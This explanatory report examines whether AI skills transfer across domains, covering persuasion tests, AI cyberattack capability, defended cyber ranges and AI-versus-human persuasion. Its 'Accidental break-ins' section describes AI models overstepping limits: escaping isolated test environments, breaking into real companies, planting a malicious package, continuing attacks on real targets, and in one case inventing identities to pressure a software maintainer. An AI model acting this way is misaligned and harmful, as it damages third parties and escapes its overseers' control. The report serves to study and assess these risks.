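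| Training | Maths test (%) | Coding test (%) | Conversation test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Chat | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on maths improved coding as much as training on chat did, although the maths problems included almost no programming. It also made the model much better at conversation, but only about half as good as the copy trained on conversation. More maths training probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since another model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers scored only 30.3% on the conversation test. Training on chat, however, improved maths almost as much as training on maths did.

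The maths and coding gains are some evidence for the deep world, and the limited gain in conversation is some evidence for the contingent one. However, in the conversation test an AI judge decided which replies were better, and a reply can be helpful and pleasant without changing anybody's mind.

Other experiments also found that transfer depends on the skill. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that a small model's maths score rose by about 20 percentage points whichever of four fields it trained in, although maths training worked best. Its scores on logic and puzzles barely changed unless it trained on logic or puzzles. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) found that practice in picking the best of several maths answers made models better at picking code, but practice on code did little for maths. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*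 (2026), models that learned to use a teacher's comments on maths problems also got better at using feedback on code.

When training in one field improves a skill in another, the model may already have had that skill. Small models have processed a great deal of maths and code before this training starts, and a few thousand prompts may mostly train them to use abilities they already have. Yin and colleagues found that most of the gain in maths and coding appeared with only 1,000 prompts, which fits that explanation. The largest models train for far longer on far more kinds of task, and they may transfer skills better than small ones. So far, the evidence is fairly good that maths and coding rise together for reasons other than developers paying to improve both, but it is much weaker for skills less related to the training.

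### Where is persuasion?

None of those experiments measured persuasion, and neither did Krakauer's five benchmarks or Zhu's twelve. The benchmarks weighted most heavily in Epoch's two components don't include a persuasion test either. Even hacking tests are nearly absent from the ECI, and Epoch had to add 34 benchmarks to make a separate version for cyber skills.

A general factor drawn from tests of maths, science and code therefore doesn't show whether a high-scoring model is persuasive, or whether persuasion is a separate ability. Persuasion might correlate with the other abilities as strongly as coding does, but researchers would have to test them together to find out, preferably in models of about the same age.

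*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) comes closest to doing so. It reports nine automated persuasion tests on the same fifteen models, from a small 2024 model to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, the model tried to convince a simulated person to eat less meat. In another, it played a con artist asking for donations, and in a third, it had to get another AI to say a secret word without noticing.

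Persuasiveness does not appear to be a single ability, because different models did well on different tests. Seven models came first on at least one test, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average rank correlation among the eight tests that gave reliable results was only 0.25, compared with 0.79 among Zhu's twelve benchmarks, which cover subjects as different as science questions and customer service.

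Most tests of rational persuasion, which relies on arguments and evidence, tracked general capability, but two of the three reliable manipulation tests did not. Manipulation could be a separate skill, but eight tests are too few to be confident, and none involved persuading a real person. The more capable models also often refused to manipulate anyone, and each refusal scored zero, so a strong model's low manipulation score may show only that it was unwilling to try. Leaving refusals out made the test results agree somewhat better, though still not well.

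## Does skill at cyberattack follow from general skill at code and reasoning?

Breaking into a computer system takes several skills, and programmers use most of them in their ordinary work. An attacker has to read unfamiliar code and work out how it will handle input its author never expected. She has to find a flaw and build an exploit for it. One exploit is often not enough, so she may have to chain several steps together and change her plan when one fails.

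Cyberattack uses some of the same skills as ordinary programming. Both involve reading code, and looking for a flaw is much like debugging, except that a programmer usually has a user's complaint to start from and an attacker doesn't. Developers also train coding models to carry out long jobs with many steps, which is useful in an attack. Building an exploit has the least in common with ordinary programming. A programmer who finds a bug fixes it and moves on, with no reason to spend a week working out how a stranger could use it to take over the computer. Modern software also has several layers of protection that make such a takeover difficult.

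So we should expect general training in code to help more with finding flaws than with exploiting them. Recent models roughly fit this, but general improvements seem to have helped with exploits more than we might have guessed.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, and limited access to it because it was so good at hacking. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. One flaw it found in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

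The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated computer and gave the model a short instruction that amounted to "please find a security flaw". The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, and ran the program to check. It repeated this until it either produced a bug report with a working demonstration or found nothing. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain interesting flaws. Another copy then read the reports and filtered out the trivial ones. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and found several dozen other problems.

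The table compares Mythos Preview with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. The figures come from Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic's safety report on the model, and *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Less serious crashes found in open-source programs, from about 7,000 starting points | at most about 275 | 595 |
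| Complete control of a program, in the same test | 0 | 10 |
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser | 2 in several hundred attempts | 181 |
| Working exploits for 898 known flaws (ExploitGym) | 15 | 157 |

Mythos Preview did somewhat better or about twice as well on the first two rows, which mostly measure whether a model can find or trigger a flaw. It did at least ten times as well on the other rows, which measure exploits.

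Anthropic found that almost every successful run in the Firefox test relied on the same two flaws, whichever crashes the model had started from, so the result is less broad than it looks. When researchers removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Altogether, it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably.

Mythos Preview also found flaws that it could not exploit. One was in software that keeps the customers of a cloud computing service separate. The model could have used the flaw to crash a machine, but it failed to build an exploit that gave it control.

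### How big was the jump?

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one score for each model, using a modified version of the method behind Epoch's general index. Most of the benchmarks test exploit building. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), so the trend would have reached its score in about November 2026. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month as Mythos Preview, was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

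Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result in its own tests. In February 2026 it had estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and both models substantially exceeded that trend.

At first it was hard to tell whether GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview was better at cyberattack. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10, but that GPT-5.5 did better on a range of security puzzles. According to Epoch AI, some early comparisons used an unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and many used tests so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

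Mythos Preview did much better than GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, a harder test. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and measures how close the model gets to running arbitrary commands. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview achieved this with 21 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 with two.

Epoch is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a big advance in finding flaws. No benchmark that measures only flaw-finding was still hard enough to be useful. Twenty-one organisations reported 142% more high-severity and critical vulnerabilities in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But through Project Glasswing, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. Older models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent that much on running them. AISLE, a security startup, says that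 even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

The result for curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, also suggests a modest advance. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools to check the code. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

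This result has two possible explanations. Mythos Preview may be no better at finding flaws than its predecessors, or curl may have so few serious flaws left that even a much better model would find almost none. The test on open-source programs is fairer because each model got one run at each starting point. In that test, Mythos Preview caused at least twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6. It is probably better at finding flaws, though by a much smaller margin than at exploiting them.

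A model that is good at writing exploits is also more useful for finding flaws, because it can confirm a suspected flaw by exploiting it. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, and curl's maintainers both remarked on how few false alarms Mythos Preview raised. Checking reports takes people a lot of time, so fewer false alarms could matter a great deal even if the model finds few flaws that older models would have missed.

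Later models have improved further. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, was only modestly better than Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's cyber tests. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was also far above the old trend.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September, scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Penligent, a security company, points out that this test supplies the flaw, so a perfect score does not mean that Astra can break into anything. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, reports that Astra's success rate on simulated multi-stage attacks was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular also tested both models on real software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at every difficulty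 level below the hardest, and it found and exploited several previously unknown flaws, but it failed most of the medium and hard challenges.

Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach "critical", the top level of the company's scale for cyber skills. OpenAI has narrowed the definition of this level since 2023. A model must now either produce working exploits for unknown flaws in "many" well-defended critical systems (the criterion previously covered all software projects), or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given a general goal.

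### By-product or direct training?

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic attribute Mythos Preview's hacking skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities", they write. The improvements that made the model better at repairing flaws also made it better at exploiting them. A few months earlier, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) had similarly said that the cybersecurity skills of the company's models jumped as the models improved in general.

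The rival explanation, an openly speculative one from outside Anthropic, is that Mythos Preview was probably the first model to have serious reinforcement learning on cyberattack and defence. Its supporters can point out that the model improved enormously at hacking, quite a lot at programming and less at most other things. Making a model bigger usually brings modest gains across many skills, so a sharp gain in one skill usually means that the developer trained for it, as happened with competition mathematics. Anthropic also had most of what it needed for this training, because it already ran many practice environments for coding and regularly tested its models' hacking skills.

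OpenAI reported such training in early 2026, two months before Mythos Preview appeared. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes that model as the first OpenAI had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities.

Hacking would also be very easy to train for, because there is a huge supply of free software to practise on and a computer can do the marking. A standard tool reliably detects certain errors in how a program uses memory. When Anthropic's researchers used it with Opus 4.6, all 112 of the bugs they sent to Firefox's developers were real. For exploits, the examiner can hide a secret that only someone who has broken in could read, so no person or AI model has to judge the result. Cheng and colleagues explain that ExploitBench also reruns each exploit with the contents of memory arranged differently, so that a model can't pass by memorising an address.

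In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured the secret 226 times but used the intended flaw in only 157 of those cases, so the score is an imperfect measure of any particular skill. The difference wouldn't matter to an attacker, who can use any flaw that works.

Direct training needs a model that is already fairly good. If a model makes 64 attempts at each task and one attempt in a hundred succeeds on average, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the 64 will work. Training can then reinforce whatever the model did in the successful attempt. If only one attempt in ten thousand succeeds, the chance is about 0.6%, and almost all the computing power is wasted. Trainers can partly get around this by rewarding partial progress, and ExploitBench already divides an exploit into 16 measurable achievements. But the model still has to make some progress on its own, which probably requires general programming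 skill. So even if Anthropic trained Mythos Preview on cyberattacks, its general skill would have mattered a great deal.

However, a sudden jump in exploits doesn't have to come from direct training, because a moderate general improvement could look like a new ability. Suppose an exploit takes ten steps and all of them have to work. A model that gets each step right 60% of the time will complete the exploit 0.6% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete it 35% of the time. The second model succeeds one and a half times as often at each step, but almost sixty times as often at the whole task. These numbers are only an illustration, since real attempts allow some retries.

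The ExploitBench results fit this. Every model could trigger the flaws it was given. Only models from Opus 4.6 onwards made any progress towards an exploit inside the "sandbox", a barrier that limits the damage a flaw can do. Only Mythos Preview could reliably escape it. The same idea explains why the jump was much smaller for finding flaws, which takes fewer steps.

Mythos Preview's general capability also improved. Anthropic tracks the overall capability of its models, and the rate of improvement increased with Mythos Preview, though the size of the increase depended on the data and method. The company attributes the increase to specific advances by its human researchers. The model's hacking skills could therefore have followed from its general improvement, but nobody outside Anthropic can say whether that improvement was large enough to explain them.

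Anthropic's statement is the best direct evidence, because Anthropic knows what it trained the model on and its critics are guessing. But it is unclear what "explicitly" rules out. Any large collection of programming tasks will include some repairs to security flaws, and a model that practises thousands of repairs will learn what flaws look like, even if nobody calls this cyber training. The by-product and direct-training explanations may therefore differ less than they seem to. In the previous section's terms, the first fits the "deep" world and the second fits the "contingent" one, but hacking is so close to programming that either could be true here and tell us little about more distant skills.

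Anthropic's training records would settle the matter. Failing that, the company's researchers could test copies of the model saved at different stages of training. A steady rise in exploit skill alongside programming skill would favour the by-product explanation, while a sudden jump when the model started practising security tasks would favour direct training. A better test would be to train two copies of a model the same way but leave the security tasks out for one.

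Outsiders have fewer options. Those who suspect that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview directly in cyber skills predict that similar training could bring existing open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain, to about the same level by the spring of 2027. Epoch AI reports estimates from AISI and Irregular that put the open-weight model GLM 5.2 between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at cyber tasks in July 2026, still well short of Mythos Preview. If the prediction comes true, it will show that direct training is enough to produce these skills in a smaller model, but not that Anthropic used it.

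### Similar models with different hacking skills

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is the closest example so far of a model trained without cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says the company did not deliberately train it on them. Its general ability is about the same as that of Mythos 5. Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, uses the same underlying model with extra safeguards. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 on an index of nine tests of economically useful work.

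The table gives their results on cyber tests, along with those of Opus 4.8, the model that Opus 5 replaced.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs in which it found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source programs it took over completely | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox attempts that produced a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Full exploits on ExploitBench | 2 | 99 | 132 |
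| Simulated attacks of many stages (CyScenarioBench) | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 produced 99 full exploits on a test where Opus 4.8 had produced two, and it found flaws as often as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic says it did not set out to teach Opus 5 to write exploits. If that is accurate, the result is strong evidence that hacking skill can be a by-product of other training. However, the training data included text generated by other models, which may have passed on some of their security knowledge.

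But Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 at building exploits, although the two have about the same general ability. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* says that Anthropic presents this as a deliberate result of avoiding training on offensive cyber tasks. That would imply that such training, or something like it, gave Mythos 5 its advantage. Alternatively, Mythos 5 may be a larger model, and size may help more with exploits than with the work that the general index measures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours for each exploit but fell behind when they had six, so the difference may lie partly in how well each model uses longer periods.

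The gap also depends on which part of an attack a test measures. AISI found Opus 5 about as good as Mythos 5 at attacking small simulated networks with weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. An attacker there has less need to invent an exploit, so being weaker at exploits should matter less. This can't fully explain the result, because Opus 5 did clearly worse than Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench, which also simulates long attacks.

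GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI did train to identify vulnerabilities, is a less informative case because its improvement on security puzzles could have come from that training or from greater skill at operating a computer. Its score on the puzzles rose to 77.6%, from 67.4% for GPT-5.2-Codex. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of ordinary software engineering, barely changed, from 56.4% to 56.8%, which by itself would suggest that the security training worked. But its score on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model operates a computer by typing commands, rose even more, from 64.0% to 77.3%, and that skill also helps with security puzzles.

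While training Claude Opus 4.7, which it released about a week after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic experimented with reducing the model's cyber skills without reducing its other abilities. Opus 4.7 was a notably better programmer than Opus 4.6. It was worse at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general. Yet when Cheng and colleagues tested Anthropic's models on twelve recent attacks against smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency), Opus 4.7 exploited one contract that no other model except Mythos Preview could. Anthropic may not have tried very hard to remove the skill, but hacking ability is probably difficult to separate from excellent programming ability.

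## Does success in cyber tests carry over to real, defended systems?

A working exploit may get an attacker into one computer, but they usually have to move through a network to reach anything valuable, often stealing passwords along the way, and finish before anyone shuts them out. Researchers test this on a *cyber range*, a simulated network where a model can attempt a multi-step attack. During 2026, models went from rarely finishing attacks on undefended ranges to reliably beating a well-protected one, and several models accidentally broke into real companies. There is much less evidence about how they perform when someone is actively defending the network.

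### AISI's cyber ranges

AISI's first two ranges were "The Last Ones" and "Cooling Tower". The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides its 32 steps into nine milestones, and AISI estimates a person would need about 20 hours to complete the range. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In both, the attacker starts with access to the network. AISI has since built harder ranges, such as Zero Energy.

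| Range | Defences | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | None | Opus 4.6: 0 of 10; GPT-5.5: 3 of 10; Mythos Preview: 3 of 10, later version 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | None | Mythos Preview: none, later version 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Strong security controls, but no defenders | GPT-5.6 Sol: none; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

AISI also counts the steps each attempt completes. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On Cooling Tower, that version got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure is little evidence of whether it could attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version completed both ranges. Models were still improving when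 they reached the limit on how much text they could process, so a higher limit would probably have produced more successes.

These two networks were easy targets because they had no defenders or security software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended companies once it had access to their networks, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

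Zero Energy was meant to be much harder. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated computer for administrators, and software that automatically looks for attacks on individual machines. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no planted way in. A model starts with a connection to the network but no account on it, and has to take control of the research section.

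AISI's chief executive wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. One GPT-6.2 Astra run took little more than five hours and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen models do this on its earlier ranges.

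So strong security controls alone did not stop these models. AISI tested them with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results measure ability and not what an ordinary customer could get them to do (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes other limitations. AISI had to turn off one important Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September onwards. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

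Some of these limitations matter less than they seem to, because real networks also have missing updates and configuration mistakes. Many also have old software and careless users, which Zero Energy did not. The more serious limitation is that no security team investigated alerts. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run lasted more than fifteen hours, which would have given an attentive team plenty of time to disconnect some machines.

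### What happens when somebody defends the network?

Long attacks give defenders many chances to notice. If each step of a 32-step attack independently has a 5% chance of alerting somebody, the attacker will get through unnoticed about 19% of the time. At 20% per step, the attacker will get through unnoticed less than once in a thousand attempts. Real steps aren't independent and defenders ignore many alerts, but an attacker that does well when alerts have no consequences could still do very badly against defenders who act on them.

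Researchers try to measure this with *dynamic* ranges, which add a defender. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes one in which an AI defender regularly checks the network for signs of an attack. It can respond by blocking connections, stopping suspicious programs, changing passwords, isolating a machine or setting up a decoy. The defender knows the network's layout, while the attacker has to discover it, and in some tests the defender had a 30-minute head start.

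Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success rates fell to between 0% and 55% when the company's automated defender changed the network's rules during the attack. The company is promoting its own technology, so this is weak evidence about how well such defenders work in general.

Tests of evasion also suggest that a model can get much better at breaking in without getting much better at staying hidden. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on tests of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 52% on evasion, up from 51%. Developers may have trained their models less on evasion, or evasion may be harder to learn.

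Irregular tested Astra on real software and devices and never saw it succeed against a fully hardened target. This is compatible with Astra's success on Zero Energy, because "hardened" covers many levels of protection. A company network that follows good practice may be much easier to enter than a product whose makers have spent years removing its flaws.

### Accidental break-ins

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. They then entered the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs, and reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In September, it added a fourth. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts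 and found no others as serious.

In all four incidents, Claude was doing an exercise in which it had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of customer or business data.
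- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

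These cases show that models can break into real organisations without human guidance, but not that they can break into well-defended ones. Anthropic says that in the first three cases Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and no complex vulnerabilities. The research model could also search thousands of targets for an easy one. We can't calculate a success rate from these cases because they include only successful break-ins.

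These incidents are more worrying as evidence about detection. Claude never tried to conceal what it had done, yet the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed. But the software library's security systems automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* reported this in August and September 2026. So OpenAI's and Anthropic's models aren't the only ones that can do this. But the number of companies a model entered doesn't show how well protected they were.

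The incidents also depended on how willing the model was to cause harm. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved similarly about 30% of the time. Mythos 5.1 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5, so lower ability can't explain its lower rate. Anthropic at first accepted that Claude attacked real targets because it thought they were simulated. It later concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards believing this, and that Mythos 5 often continued its attack even when researchers made it clearer that the targets were real.

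In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argues that the OpenAI incident was mostly a failure of containment, and that the security fundamentals of the past thirty years still decide the outcome. That seems right for the companies with weak passwords. It is less convincing for OpenAI's test environment, because the models escaped through an unknown flaw that nobody could have patched. Good containment would have needed another barrier behind the one that failed.

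AISI had its own incident the same month. It had deliberately given models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off their cyber safeguards. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

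This attack needed both hacking and persuasion, and it failed because one reader was suspicious, which made the code useless as a way in. One failure can't show that Mythos 5 is bad at persuasion, and AISI thinks the margin was narrow in several of the cases. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped every run within about an hour, though the unsanctioned behaviour had begun three days earlier.

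### Deliberate attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that people had deliberately used its coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to what the company believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group tried to get into roughly thirty organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases.

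Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, but people chose the targets, built the system that directed it, and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign. Claude also sometimes claimed to have found login details that didn't work, so somebody had to check its results.

This is good evidence that AI can do most of the work in a real intrusion, but weaker evidence that it could run one alone. Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could check. The models of 2026 are also far better at cyberattack than the one these hackers used, so the way humans and AI split the work in 2025 is probably a poor guide to what is possible now.

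A scare in October 2026 showed how defenders respond when they expect an attack. With the help of OpenAI and Google models, security researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported the release of fixes on 21 October. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would build exploits before website owners could install the fixes. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites.

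By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation. Five days is a short time, and a careful intruder might not have been noticed. Still, a working exploit for very common software doesn't automatically lead to a catastrophe, because people can install fixes or, if they don't have time, take systems offline.

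### What an attacker needs besides skill

An attacker first needs access to a capable model. Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests, and they monitor accounts for misuse. When OpenAI tested attempts to bypass these refusals, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still succeeded, but repeated attempts give the company more chances to notice the misuse.

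Attackers can avoid this problem by using open-weight models, which they can run on their own computers with the safeguards removed. AISI found that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI warns that this doesn't show how soon open models will match the more recent jump in performance by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

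Attackers also need access to the target. XBOW, a company that tests security by attacking systems, found that Mythos Preview was exceptionally good at reading source code but still depended on interacting with a running system. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that taking away the running system hurt the model's performance more than taking away the code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code. Many other flaws come from how an owner has configured a system or combined its parts, which an outsider may not be able to see.

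Defenders can reduce this access. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to expose less of their networks to the internet and to install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Reducing exposure would help even against undiscovered flaws, because an attacker can't send anything to a machine it can't reach.

### Does AI favour attack or defence?

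AI may favour attackers, partly because attacks cost little. The median successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so a criminal with a similar model could afford to attack hundreds of companies and profit from the few that were careless. Attackers also need less expertise. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* points out that AI agents can now write and run attack scripts on demand. The paper also reports that one model used progress a different model had already made against the same target, which saved time and money. If an organisation only partly cleans up after one intruder, the next may therefore find it easier to attack.

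The hardest part for defenders is fixing a flaw once it has been found. Someone has to write a patch, check that it doesn't break anything, and get every user to install it. Municipal water systems and electric utilities may lack the money or staff for this. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that the US government should provide funds and technical expertise, and that Congress should also pay to diagnose and patch flaws at important non-profits.

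Defenders can use the same models with better information than attackers have. They have the source code and the running system, and they know how their networks are supposed to work. They also don't have to hide. Anthropic estimated that its partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find many thousands of serious vulnerabilities within a few weeks, sometimes twice as many as they would normally find in a year. In a two-week exercise, AISI used several frontier models to search a test version of its own cloud platform. It found and fixed a mistake that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

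A single repair can also protect many people. When a software company fixes a flaw in its browser, attackers can no longer use that flaw against any computer that installs the update. Defenders can also share what they know about a flaw, which an attacker would have to keep secret. Over many years, this could leave important software with few flaws that even a very capable model could find, as long as programmers don't add new flaws as fast as they fix old ones.

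AI seems more likely to favour defenders at large software companies, and attackers at organisations that run old systems and can't repair them quickly. Much depends on who gets each new model first. Anthropic gave defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and if open-weight models continue to trail the leading models by about four to seven months, defenders have roughly that long to find and repair flaws before anyone can use a similar model without safeguards. A browser company can repair many flaws in that time, but a water utility may not yet have the money to replace its equipment.

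## Can AI out-persuade skilled people, and move them against their own interests?

In 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford, AISI and elsewhere compared AI models with skilled humans at persuading real people, and the models were clearly more persuasive. It is much less clear whether AI is better than trained people at getting someone to act against their own interests, which many catastrophe scenarios require.

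### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion. The researchers preregistered all four, meaning they published their plans before collecting any data.

The first three experiments measured attitudes. Participants rated how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text, typically for about 14 minutes, with an AI model or a human persuader, without knowing which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table gives each group's effect in percentage points (pp), beyond any change in the control group.

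| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | £24 an hour, about £8 more per conversation, prizes of up to £1,000 | About 13 conversations during the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 more per conversation, same prizes | Three weeks' notice, 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
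| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about £10 more per conversation, same prizes | Another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, same prizes | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They also chose the ten positions, picking the ones they expected to argue best. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The AI side was six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, the newest from early 2026.

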